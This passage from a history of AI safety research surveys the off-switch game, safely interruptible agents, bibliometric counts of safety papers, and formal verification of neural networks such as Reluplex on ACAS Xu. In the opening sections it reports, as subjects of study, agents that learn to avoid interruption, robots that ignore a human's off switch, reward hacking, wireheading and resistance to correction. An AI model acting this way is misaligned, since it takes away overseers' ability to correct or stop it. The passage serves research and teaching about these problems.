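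Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and waiting for the human to decide is worth 6. If the robot were certain that the action was good, waiting would gain nothing. The incentive to keep the switch available therefore comes from uncertainty about what the human wants, but it also depends on the human's judgement. If the human chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, and a robot that thinks *e* is above 40% does better by ignoring the human.

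In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic because it modelled the human as an irrational player. They also considered some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that the robot's uncertainty is normally distributed. Technical disputes like this one, among people who take the problem seriously, are one sign that a research topic has become established.

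In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that learn from experience, including the experience of being interrupted when somebody presses a "big red button". Orseau worked at DeepMind, and Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and also listed MIRI as an affiliation. Such an agent may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Suppose a robot can do a job worth 6 indoors or one worth 10 outside, but half the times it goes outside, an operator sends it back in with nothing. Sarsa, a common learning algorithm, values going outside by what the robot actually does next, so its estimate settles at 5 and the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning, another common algorithm, uses the value of the best action available at the next step, whether or not the robot takes it, so its estimate stays at 10 however often the operator intervenes.

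In a paper published at UAI in 2016, Orseau and Armstrong formally defined safe interruptibility, proved that Q-learning already satisfies it, and showed that a simple change makes Sarsa satisfy it too. Krakovna noted in December 2016 that the conference also included "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", a theory of how several agents can learn to predict each other. Abstract work of the kind MIRI favoured could therefore pass peer review when it came with theorems, at least at a conference that welcomed theory.

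### What reviewers could value without the safety motive

The other two papers of the seven came out in 2019. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, addressed negative side effects, the first problem in "Concrete Problems". People have already arranged the places where they live and work, so a robot can infer some of their preferences from the state in which it finds those places. An unbroken vase in the middle of a room suggests that somebody has been walking around it, so a robot can infer that people care about the vase even if its reward doesn't include it. In small simulated environments, the method could infer from the starting state both which side effects to avoid and how people wanted things organised. It doesn't guarantee that a robot will avoid every serious side effect, since the starting state shows only preferences that people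 have had a chance to act on.

ICML accepted a related paper, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019). It examined whether a program that infers rewards from behaviour could also learn how people systematically fall short of their own goals, for example through short-sightedness.

All seven papers offered something to a reviewer who had never heard of a safety agenda or thought little of one:

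| Paper | Venue | Value apart from safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safely Interruptible Agents | UAI 2016 | Theorems about two standard learning algorithms |
| Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning | NIPS 2016 | A general model of teaching robots, and an easier way to solve it |
| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | NIPS 2017 | Cheap training on tasks with no written reward |
| Inverse Reward Design | NIPS 2017 | Rewards that carry over to new environments |
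| The Off-Switch Game | IJCAI 2017 | A simple model of when to defer to a person |
| Preferences Implicit in the State of the World | ICLR 2019 | A new source of data about preferences |
| Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases | ICML 2019 | More accurate inference from imperfect behaviour |

Authors could also choose how to present their work. The ICLR paper's abstract is about robots that ignore whatever a reward function omits, which is the fourth step of Russell's argument. But its five keywords all name established techniques, such as inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning, and none mentions safety or alignment. Keywords help readers and reviewers find papers in their own specialty, so this was a sensible way to reach people who could judge the mathematics.

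Reviewers could recognise a paper on a safety topic as machine learning. The NIPS reviewers easily connected these papers to existing research, and two of the three who reviewed the paper on human preferences thought it too similar to earlier work.

The authors' background probably helped them get published. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, both robotics researchers at Berkeley, co-wrote five of the seven papers, and Abbeel had done some of the best-known early work on learning from demonstrations. They knew the literature that reviewers would compare their papers with. A student elsewhere without such supervisors might have found it harder to publish the same ideas. The concentration of papers among a few researchers also limited the subject matter. Krakovna observed that most of the six long-term safety papers she picked out at NIPS 2016 were related to inverse reinforcement learning, and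 hoped for more variety the following year. Only two of the six were in the main conference, and one of those two, by Turchetta and colleagues, belonged to the older literature on safe exploration.

### Influential work that stayed in preprint

Some of the best-known safety writing of the period has no conference version:

- "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is the agenda itself.
- "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017), from DeepMind, is a set of small simulated environments for testing whether agents behave safely.
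- "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), from OpenAI, proposes training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who might then be able to supervise answers that would be too hard to check alone.
- "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) argues that training could produce a system which itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal could differ from the one it was trained on.

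NIPS and ICML did not reveal which papers they rejected, so the lack of a conference version doesn't show whether a paper was rejected or never submitted. "Concrete Problems" and "Risks from Learned Optimization" were most likely never submitted. A main-track paper usually presents a new method, theorem or experiment in about eight pages. "Concrete Problems" is much longer and mostly organises problems and suggests experiments for others to do, while "Risks from Learned Optimization" is a long conceptual argument.

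The other two papers would have been more plausible submissions, and the explanation for them is less certain. "AI Safety Gridworlds" had experiments but acknowledged that most of its problems had already appeared in the literature, which reviewers might have counted against it. In some of its environments, the agent learns from one reward while the experimenter scores it on another that it never sees. The paper anticipated the objection that this is unfair to the agent. It replied that the same thing is likely to happen in real situations where safety matters, and that an algorithm can still find the right behaviour when its reward is wrong. Reviewers used to comparing algorithms by how much reward they earn might not have accepted this reply.

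Three of the four preprints share at least one author with the paper on human preferences, which NIPS accepted. These authors could get safety work through peer review when it took a suitable form. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also needed conference papers less than doctoral students did.

An unusual format can't explain every absence from the main tracks. Krakovna and three DeepMind colleagues developed a conventional algorithm for avoiding side effects, which penalises an agent for making parts of its environment unreachable. dblp lists the paper in the proceedings of the 2019 IJCAI safety workshop. Reviewers at a leading conference may have rejected it first, or the authors may have preferred an audience that cared about the problem. ICLR had accepted Shah and colleagues' paper on side effects the same year, so the topic alone did not rule a paper out.

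### Acceptance rates and missing rejections

The seven acceptances show that reviewers would accept safety papers, but not whether they accepted them at a lower rate than other papers. Calculating that rate requires the number of safety papers submitted. ICLR comes closest to providing that number because it publicly posts submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2019 Venue Overview* counts 502 acceptances out of 1,579 submissions, or 32%. The rate was about 35% excluding the 160 withdrawn papers.

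Even a complete list of safety submissions to ICLR would allow only a rough comparison between their acceptance rate and that of other papers. If there had been 20 in 2019 and reviewers had treated them like all the others, about six would have been accepted, but chance alone could easily have produced any number from three to ten. Only a very large bias would show up in one year's results. The comparison would also depend on whether papers on adversarial examples were counted as safety papers.

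The NIPS reviews have a different bias, because they cover only accepted papers. They still include harsh comments, since the conference accepted some papers over reviewers' objections. In the ten reviews of the three papers, no reviewer called the safety motive speculative, premature or outside the scope of the conference. Reviewers who thought so may have reviewed other papers that NIPS rejected, or may have raised only technical objections because these are easier to defend.

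Authors who expected reviewers to be hostile to superintelligence could also leave it out, emphasise household robots, or send the paper to a workshop. The reviews would then show no hostility, even if the expectation of it had determined what the authors wrote.

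## Counts of safety papers and citations

The seven main-track papers on objectives and interruption show that such work could pass peer review, but not how much of it researchers were doing. Several groups have tried to estimate the amount by counting safety papers. Their counts for 2019 range from nine to roughly 4,000, mostly because they searched different sources and defined safety differently.

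### Three totals for 2019

The lowest total comes from a 2026 project that used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety meant misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems, so a paper on making an ordinary image classifier more dependable counted as reliability. The model classified 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, or 0.3%. With so few safety papers, a handful of errors would change the share considerably.

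In 2020, two people compiled a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They asked 17 organisations with some focus on safety, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, for lists of their work, and added papers from the references of review articles. They counted preprints as well as published papers. They included only papers motivated by the safety of transformative AI, and left out any that researchers would probably have written without that concern. They found 73 technical papers that these organisations produced in 2019, and 92 when they included other authors, whom they covered less thoroughly.

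This test suits the question of how the field responded because it is meant to separate researchers who shared the agendas' concerns from those who happened to work on a related topic. But applying it requires guessing researchers' motives. One researcher objected that the database included much of DeepMind's work on robust neural networks but omitted almost identical work by doctoral students elsewhere. One of the compilers replied that most of the DeepMind papers should probably be excluded too.

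The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, searched much more widely. Its staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and wrote rules, many using keywords, to predict which others were about safety. They then trained a classifier on the results and ran it on all English-language AI articles in a large scholarly database. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 safety articles came out between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research, and that the yearly number grew by 315%. If growth was steady, about 3,900 appeared in 2019.

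| Count | Where the counters looked | What they counted | Total for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 classification | Papers accepted at three leading conferences | Misalignment and risks from advanced AI | 9 |
| 2020 database | Safety organisations' own lists, reference lists of reviews | Technical work motivated by transformative AI | 92 |
| ETO | English-language AI articles of all kinds | Anything that helps AI work as intended with few side effects | About 3,900 |

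At least 83 of the 92 papers in the database must have appeared outside the three leading conferences, unless the language model overlooked some of them. A researcher who followed only those conferences would therefore have missed most of the work by the agendas' authors and their colleagues.

### Why 0.3%, 2% and 8.3% do not conflict

In its partial data for 2026, the conference project found 999 safety papers out of 11,979, or 8.3%. ETO's 2% is far higher than the conference figure for 2019 and far lower than the one for 2026.

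The 2026 figure differs from ETO's because it comes from four years after ETO's period ends. For 2019 to 2022, which both counts cover, the conference project found 114 safety papers out of 16,042, or 0.7%. Different definitions could easily account for the gap between 0.7% and ETO's 2%.

ETO made its definition broad on purpose. It includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias along with alignment and badly specified rewards. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI research treats racial harm, used a narrow definition much like the conference project's and published rules for borderline cases. The two definitions would sort some typical papers like this:

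| Subject of the paper | ETO | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Making an image classifier resist altered road signs | Safety | Reliability |
| Explaining a loan decision to the applicant | Safety | Ethics |
| Reducing bias in a hiring system | Safety | Ethics |
| Stopping users from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice | Safety | Safety |
| Keeping a highly capable agent from exploiting its reward | Safety | Safety |

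ETO's rules ordinarily exclude research agendas, so "Concrete Problems" itself would probably not count as AI safety research.

A comparison of two other studies gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. Their idea of safety was broad and included robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva and Oduro re-sorted 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety:

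| Class under the narrower definition | Share | Approximate number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

If the same 27.3% of ETO's safety articles met the narrow definition, safety's share of its articles would fall from 2% to about 0.5%, close to the 0.7% at the conferences. The match is partly luck, because ETO's definition differs from Roytburg and Miller's, and very few of its roughly 1.5 million articles came from a leading conference. The share also varied by country. Semafor reported, using ETO's data, that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, but only 1% of those from China.

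Two studies found similar proportions of safety papers but mostly disagreed about which papers those were. Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 of the 102,329 papers they collected as purely about safety, or 2.8%. Silva and Oduro arrived at 2,182 out of 69,290, or 3.1%.

### Growth in numbers and in share

More safety papers do not necessarily mean more interest in safety, because AI research as a whole was growing quickly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that publication sped up after 2015 in all five of the subfields it covers.

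ETO's 315% growth figure means about four times as many safety articles came out in 2022 as in 2017. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole more than doubled over the same years, so safety's share of it at most roughly doubled. Even this may be too high, because ETO lists publication year among the clues its staff used to tell safety articles from unrelated ones. If their rules treated recent articles as more likely to be about safety, some of the measured growth came from the method.

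Conference shares account for the field's growth because they compare safety papers with the other papers accepted that year. Silva and Oduro's figures come from ten machine learning, language and ethics conferences, including the three in the 2026 project.

| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | – |
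| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2021–2022 | 79 (0.8%) | 126 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | – |

The columns agree closely, but they are not independent evidence, because they cover many of the same papers and both teams used DeepSeek language models and nearly the same four classes. Silva and Oduro also tested their labels against those of a model from another company. The two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep the paper as safety or ethics, but agreed much less reliably on whether that concern was a main goal or a side note. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but errors of this kind are very unlikely to have produced a thirteenfold rise in share.

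For the first several years after the agendas, safety papers, narrowly defined, remained a very small share of what the leading conferences published. In 2022, they were about 1% of the papers at the three conferences, though nearly 70% of surveyed conference authors wanted safety research, defined more broadly, to have higher priority. Most of the growth came after 2023, when researchers had chatbots to study.

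The people doing the work also changed. The 2026 project searched the papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found ties in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve. The search missed some connections, and nine papers are too few to give a precise share. Still, a good part of the small amount of safety research at the leading conferences in 2019 came from people employed or funded by safety organisations.

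Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2016 or 2017. A hand count of known main-track papers on learning the right objective gives one at NIPS in 2016 and two in 2017, with none at ICML or ICLR. These are minimums. The same kind of hand count gives two for 2019, while the language model's count was nine. If the earlier hand counts are equally incomplete, the real totals would be about four or five in 2016 and nine in 2017. These figures are too uncertain to show whether the share rose, fell or stayed level between 2016 and 2019.

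The 2020 database goes back to 2016, but its trend from 2019 to 2020 depends on which formats are counted. Technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 to 50, which puzzled the compilers. With blog posts included, the total rose from 125 to 161. Some 2020 papers may also be missing because they were too recent for reviews to cite or for organisations to have listed.

By the broad definition, the number of safety papers kept growing. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially large jump in 2023. In later data on ETO's website, American authors wrote 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

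### Which problems researchers took up

Juric and colleagues (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers up to 2019, using separate search terms for each topic. They checked what proportion of the results belonged to the topic, with 90% as their standard. They found the least work on reward hacking and interruptibility. Searches like this probably undercount new topics, because researchers have not yet agreed on names for them. A paper about interruptibility might use the word "corrigibility" or describe an off switch.

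Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, relied less on the words that authors chose. They started from a map of scientific literature that groups publications by how they cite each other, and found 42 AI clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a safety keyword. After reading titles from each cluster and then checking random samples of abstracts, they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers, about 0.8% of the 1.9 million papers in all the clusters devoted mainly to AI.

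| Topic | Clusters | Papers | Papers actually on the topic (estimate) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 | Almost none before 2014, very fast from about 2017 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 | Fast in the second half of the 2010s |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500–2,900 | Steady in the early 2010s, then faster, but less than the others |

The estimates in the fourth column multiply the size of each cluster by the share of sampled papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant. Reward learning has a range because they give two different shares for each of two clusters. For one of these, the share is 81% in one table and 56% in another. Either way, reward learning was the smallest topic and the one most loosely connected to safety. Toner and Acharya included work on robots that copy human demonstrations, which they considered borderline, and thought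 that much of the work was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

Toner and Acharya's keywords for reward learning included "corrigibility", "wireheading" (an agent tampering with its own reward signal) and "specification gaming" (exploiting a badly written objective). None of the eight clusters was about these subjects, and all three reward learning clusters were about robots and the people who teach them. Work on reward hacking and interruption existed, but there was too little of it, or it was too scattered, for this method to find a cluster. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their search because so many machine learning papers use the term, so the method could not measure work on that subject.

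The two topics that grew fastest were not central to "Concrete Problems". Interpretability was not among its five problems, and most robustness papers were about adversarial examples, which concern attacks rather than accidents. Work on both topics also predated the paper. Toner and Acharya single out six heavily cited papers on which the three areas drew, all published before "Concrete Problems". The two on adversarial examples date from 2014 and 2015. The three on reward learning date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, and one of them is by Russell and Andrew Ng.

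Research on adversarial examples and interpretability would probably have grown without any safety agenda. Adversarial examples are a security problem, and researchers can measure progress on them with standard sets of images. For interpretability, Toner and Acharya point to the European Union's 2016 data protection law, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The EU came a close second to the United States in interpretability research. Toner and Acharya also suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn people away from related problems. No law encouraged work on reward hacking, and shared test environments for it were only just appearing when the period ended.

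*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) was stricter about motive and included only papers that stated a clear need for safe AI. The papers also had to have lessons beyond a single application. In November 2023, the review searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It also followed citations from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems", to find others. It kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them into eight types of risk.

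The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", covered agents that tamper with their rewards, agents that resist correction, and existential risk, so it included much of what MIRI and Russell had worried about. Attacks ranked sixth of the eight groups, although they dominate Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters. Many papers on adversarial examples were probably excluded because they don't mention a need for safe AI.

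One of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's larger groups is "system misspecification". Its examples include badly chosen model settings, slow retraining, and ways to make a model forget private data, so it has little to do with misspecified objectives in Russell's sense. Papers on goals that conflict with human preferences fall mostly under "lack of control enforcement", a mid-sized group. The review's search terms also favoured robustness. A paper on reward hacking that never used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" could enter the review only through citations.

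The theoretical work closest to MIRI's first agenda also remained small. Silva and Oduro's data include about six papers on the theory of ideal agents in 2020 and eight in 2025. The subject's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% over that period because the rest of safety research grew.

Reward learning eventually became popular in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that Christiano and colleagues scaled up in 2017, but these studies were too early to measure that growth. A search for preprints on the technique gives 25 papers for 2021 and 1,777 for 2025. Counts that require a safety motive would leave out many of these papers, even though they build on one of the clearest successes of the period.

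### Who cited "Concrete Problems"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has at least 3,661 citations on Google Scholar, a large number for a paper that no conference published, though one of the two early papers on adversarial examples already had more than 6,000 by early 2022. ETO estimates that the average article on safety, broadly defined, had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

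There appears to be no published yearly count of citations to "Concrete Problems", so it is unclear how many of the 3,661 came before 2020. The total could reflect quick recognition by machine learning researchers in 2016 and 2017, or modest early interest followed by thousands of citations after chatbots made safety a popular subject.

The best evidence about who cited "Concrete Problems" comes from Toner and Acharya's map. The paper is in a mixed cluster of 1,268 publications on the future of AI, not in any of their robustness or reward learning clusters. It is the second most cited publication in that cluster, after *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 popular book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Next are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Toner and Acharya judged only about 41% of the cluster relevant to AI safety, and the rest included philosophy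 of intelligence and studies of public opinion.

This placement is surprising because "Concrete Problems" deliberately left out superintelligence. One explanation is that people who wrote about AI risk in general cited the paper more consistently than people who trained robots or classifiers. But the map may exaggerate this difference. "Concrete Problems" surveyed about 170 papers from many specialties, so it may not fit well in any technical cluster. Hundreds of robustness researchers could have cited it without moving it into their cluster, where most citations went to papers on adversarial examples.

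No published study appears to have sorted the citing works by how they used the paper. The six below are a convenience sample, made up of one technical paper from the period and five later works about the safety field or its problems. They show some of the uses but not how common each one is.

| Citing work | Use of "Concrete Problems" | Did it work on one of the five problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Cited in the introduction, on objectives that conflict with human values | Yes, scalable oversight |
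| Juric and colleagues | A general survey, and a source on safe exploration | No, it counted papers |
| Toner and Acharya | An influential publication in a cluster | No, it mapped the field |
| Raji and Dobbe (2024) | The subject of the whole paper | Yes, through real cases |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | A starting point for finding other papers, and an example of a review | No, it reviewed the field |
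| Roytburg and Miller | The agenda that turned philosophical worries into technical problems | No, it studied who works with whom |

The six papers are studies of the field, so it is unsurprising that four of them used "Concrete Problems" as a landmark. A random sample would contain many more technical papers and could give quite different results.

Somebody would have to read each paper to tell whether it worked on a safety problem or only mentioned one, because sorting citations by where they appear would not separate the two. Christiano and colleagues cited "Concrete Problems" in their introduction and then worked on one of its problems, but another author could cite it in the same place just to make a paper on robot control sound more important.

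Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, engaged with the agenda most closely. They took three of its problems, found a real system that fit each one, and looked for difficulties that the original framework did not account for.

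## Formal methods researchers and verified AI

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia and Sadigh, 2016), another safety agenda, was one of the first papers to cite "Concrete Problems". It is dated 26 June 2016, a few days after "Concrete Problems" came out. Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh were formal methods researchers at Berkeley. Chip designers routinely prove that their designs meet stated requirements, and Seshia and Sadigh wanted engineers to be able to do the same for AI systems. Shankar Sastry joined them as an author for a revised version in October 2017.

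### The three inputs of a proof

Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a precise property to prove. Take a car with a camera, a neural network that reports obstacles in the camera's images, and a controller that brakes when the network reports one:

1. The system model describes the network, the controller and the car's motion.
2. The environment model describes the road, the weather and everything else that moves.
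3. The property is that the car, while moving, always stays at least two metres from any object.

A program called a verifier then outputs yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the car gets too close. A "yes" means that the car never gets too close in any sequence of events the two models allow, which no amount of test driving can show.

In a simplified version of the proof, the car travels at 20 metres per second, the controller takes half a second to react, and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car covers 10 metres before it starts braking and 25 metres while braking (20² ÷ (2 × 8)). If the network reports every stationary obstacle by the time it is 37 metres away, the car will stop with at least two metres to spare.

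The conclusion depends on the inputs. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 62 metres to stop, and a network that reports obstacles at 37 metres is no longer good enough.

### Five challenges

Machine learning makes all three inputs harder to write and the proof harder to find. In the 2016 version, Seshia and Sadigh describe five challenges and suggest a principle for meeting each.

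*Modelling the environment.* A chip designer knows which signals enter the chip, but nobody can list everything in rush-hour traffic that might matter to a car. Formal methods researchers often handle uncertainty by letting the environment do anything within wide limits. For a car, the verifier would then report many crashes that could never happen, such as ones involving pedestrians who run at impossible speeds. Seshia and Sadigh suggest working out which assumptions are enough for a proof and having the system check that they hold while it runs. The braking proof assumes a dry road, so the car could measure its grip and slow down when the assumption fails.

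No one can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Seshia and Sadigh argue that such a definition may be unnecessary, because engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole car instead. A requirement such as "stay two metres from any object" does not mention the car's neural network. A rough requirement is enough for testing the network by itself, and software could infer one from examples of the system's behaviour.

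A system that learns is hard to model because a trained network is hard to describe in simpler terms and changes whenever engineers retrain it. Seshia and Sadigh proposed using a simplified model that includes the network's uncertainty. In such a model, the network might miss at most one nearby obstacle in 10,000, and the verifier would then calculate the probability of a collision. They also hoped that learning systems would explain their predictions, which would make the systems easier to model.

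Because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, engineers need test images that are unusual but still possible. Seshia and Sadigh propose software that generates random scenes as test data. The scenes must be legal (cars stand on roads, not in mid-air), resemble real ones, and be varied enough.

A car combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and for many such systems no algorithm can answer every yes-or-no question about what they will do. Seshia and Sadigh suggest relying partly on simulation and on checks while the system runs. They also want verifiers to measure how close a system comes to violating a property. For example, a car that stops 2.1 metres from a wall and one that stops 10 metres away both keep the required distance, but the first has a much smaller margin.

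The 2017 revision combined the last two challenges and added a new one, designing systems to be correct from the start. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry thought this would be difficult or impossible for self-driving cars. As a fallback, they suggested pairing a complex, error-prone component with a simpler, verified one that can take over. In the car, the simpler component could be a radar-controlled brake.

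### Proving a property of a small network

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z*. In the common type called a ReLU, the unit outputs *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is max(0, *z*). Suppose the car also has a tiny network that decides how hard to brake. Its only input is *d*, the distance to an obstacle in tens of metres, and it has two ReLU units:

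*h*₁ = max(0, 3 − *d*)

*h*₂ = max(0, 1 − *d*)

braking = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The car brakes at full strength, 2, for any obstacle within 10 metres. Beyond that, braking weakens with distance and reaches zero at 30 metres. The property to prove is that braking is at least 1 for every obstacle within 20 metres, that is, for every *d* from 0 to 2. Testing a few distances cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many.

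A quick method is to find the range of each unit separately. Over these distances *h*₁ lies between 1 and 3, and *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so braking lies between 0 and 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the lower bound combines the lowest *h*₁, which occurs at 20 metres, with the highest *h*₂, which occurs at zero.

An exact method considers each unit's two states. Since 3 − *d* is positive throughout the range, *h*₁ is always 3 − *d*. The other unit can be in either state:

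- If *d* is at most 1, then *h*₂ = 1 − *d*, and braking is (3 − *d*) − (1 − *d*) = 2.
- If *d* is between 1 and 2, then *h*₂ = 0, and braking is 3 − *d*, which is at least 1.

Together the two cases cover every distance, so the property holds. If the property had covered obstacles up to 25 metres away, the second case would have produced a counterexample, because braking at 25 metres is only 0.5.

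This method becomes impractical as networks grow, because a network with *n* undecided units has up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Their own method, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex looks for a counterexample and represents each unit by two variables, one for the value that enters the ReLU and one for the value that leaves it. During the search the two may temporarily disagree. Reluplex repairs the disagreements one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range that each variable can have, which often settles a unit's state without a split. For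 the braking network, this kind of narrowing is enough. Suppose there were a counterexample, with braking below 1:

1. *h*₂ is at most 1, so *h*₁ must be below 2.
2. *h*₁ is 3 − *d*, so *d* must be above 1.
3. Then 1 − *d* is negative, so *h*₂ is 0.
4. Braking now equals *h*₁, so *h*₁ must be below 1 and *d* above 2. The property covers only distances up to 2, so there is no counterexample.

On real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

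### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues at Stanford tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers were exploring whether to replace it with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network uses the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft to score five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers, whereas earlier verification tools had handled about 20 hidden units.

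| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" gets a good enough score | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
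| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Reluplex far outperformed existing general-purpose solvers on eight simpler questions about two of the networks. It solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of five other solvers solved three within its four-hour limit.

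The counterexample in the last row of the table exposed a real fault, because the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, so the requirement was wrong. People had specified a property they did not need, even though ACAS Xu is about as favourable a case for formal specification as machine learning offers.

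Even the positive results are slightly weaker than proofs. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues admit that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee correct answers. They also verified only the advice, not whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move.

In their safety agenda, Amodei and colleagues praised researchers who had verified an earlier, non-neural aircraft collision-avoidance system, but added that formal verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning. Within a year, Katz and colleagues exceeded the expectations this set by verifying useful properties of neural networks for the same kind of task.

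### Certified robustness

Reluplex could also check whether a small change to an input alters a network's output, a question that interested many machine learning researchers. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input if changing each number in the input by at most δ never changes the network's answer. At one of their five test points, Reluplex found a change that altered the answer for δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025. Robustness proved in this way is known as certified robustness.

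Work on verification soon reached the main conference tracks. In 2018 NeurIPS published a paper by Bunel and colleagues on "branch and bound", which divides a verification problem into parts and discards each part as soon as a rough calculation settles it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool still uses branch and bound, and its developers cite the Bunel paper for the technique. In 2019 ICLR accepted a paper by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake on another robustness verifier, which is also still used as a reference, for example in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

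Researchers also improved the rough calculations. The ranges for the braking network were too loose because they ignored the connection between *h*₁ and *h*₂, which a linear bound preserves. For distances from 0 to 2, *h*₂ never rises above the line 1 − *d*/2. Braking is therefore at least (3 − *d*) − (1 − *d*/2) = 2 − *d*/2, which is never below 1 in this range. This proves the property without splitting, and graphics processors can do the calculation for many units at once. Other researchers instead changed the training to make the finished network easier to verify.

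Certified robustness suited machine learning conferences because it needs almost no specification. The requirement that the label must not change works for any classifier. But a robustness proof covers only small changes to particular inputs, and it doesn't show that the original label was right. If a car's network recognises a pedestrian in an image, a certificate can guarantee that it will still do so after slight noise is added, but the certificate doesn't help if the network missed the pedestrian in the original image.

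### VerifAI and the search for failures

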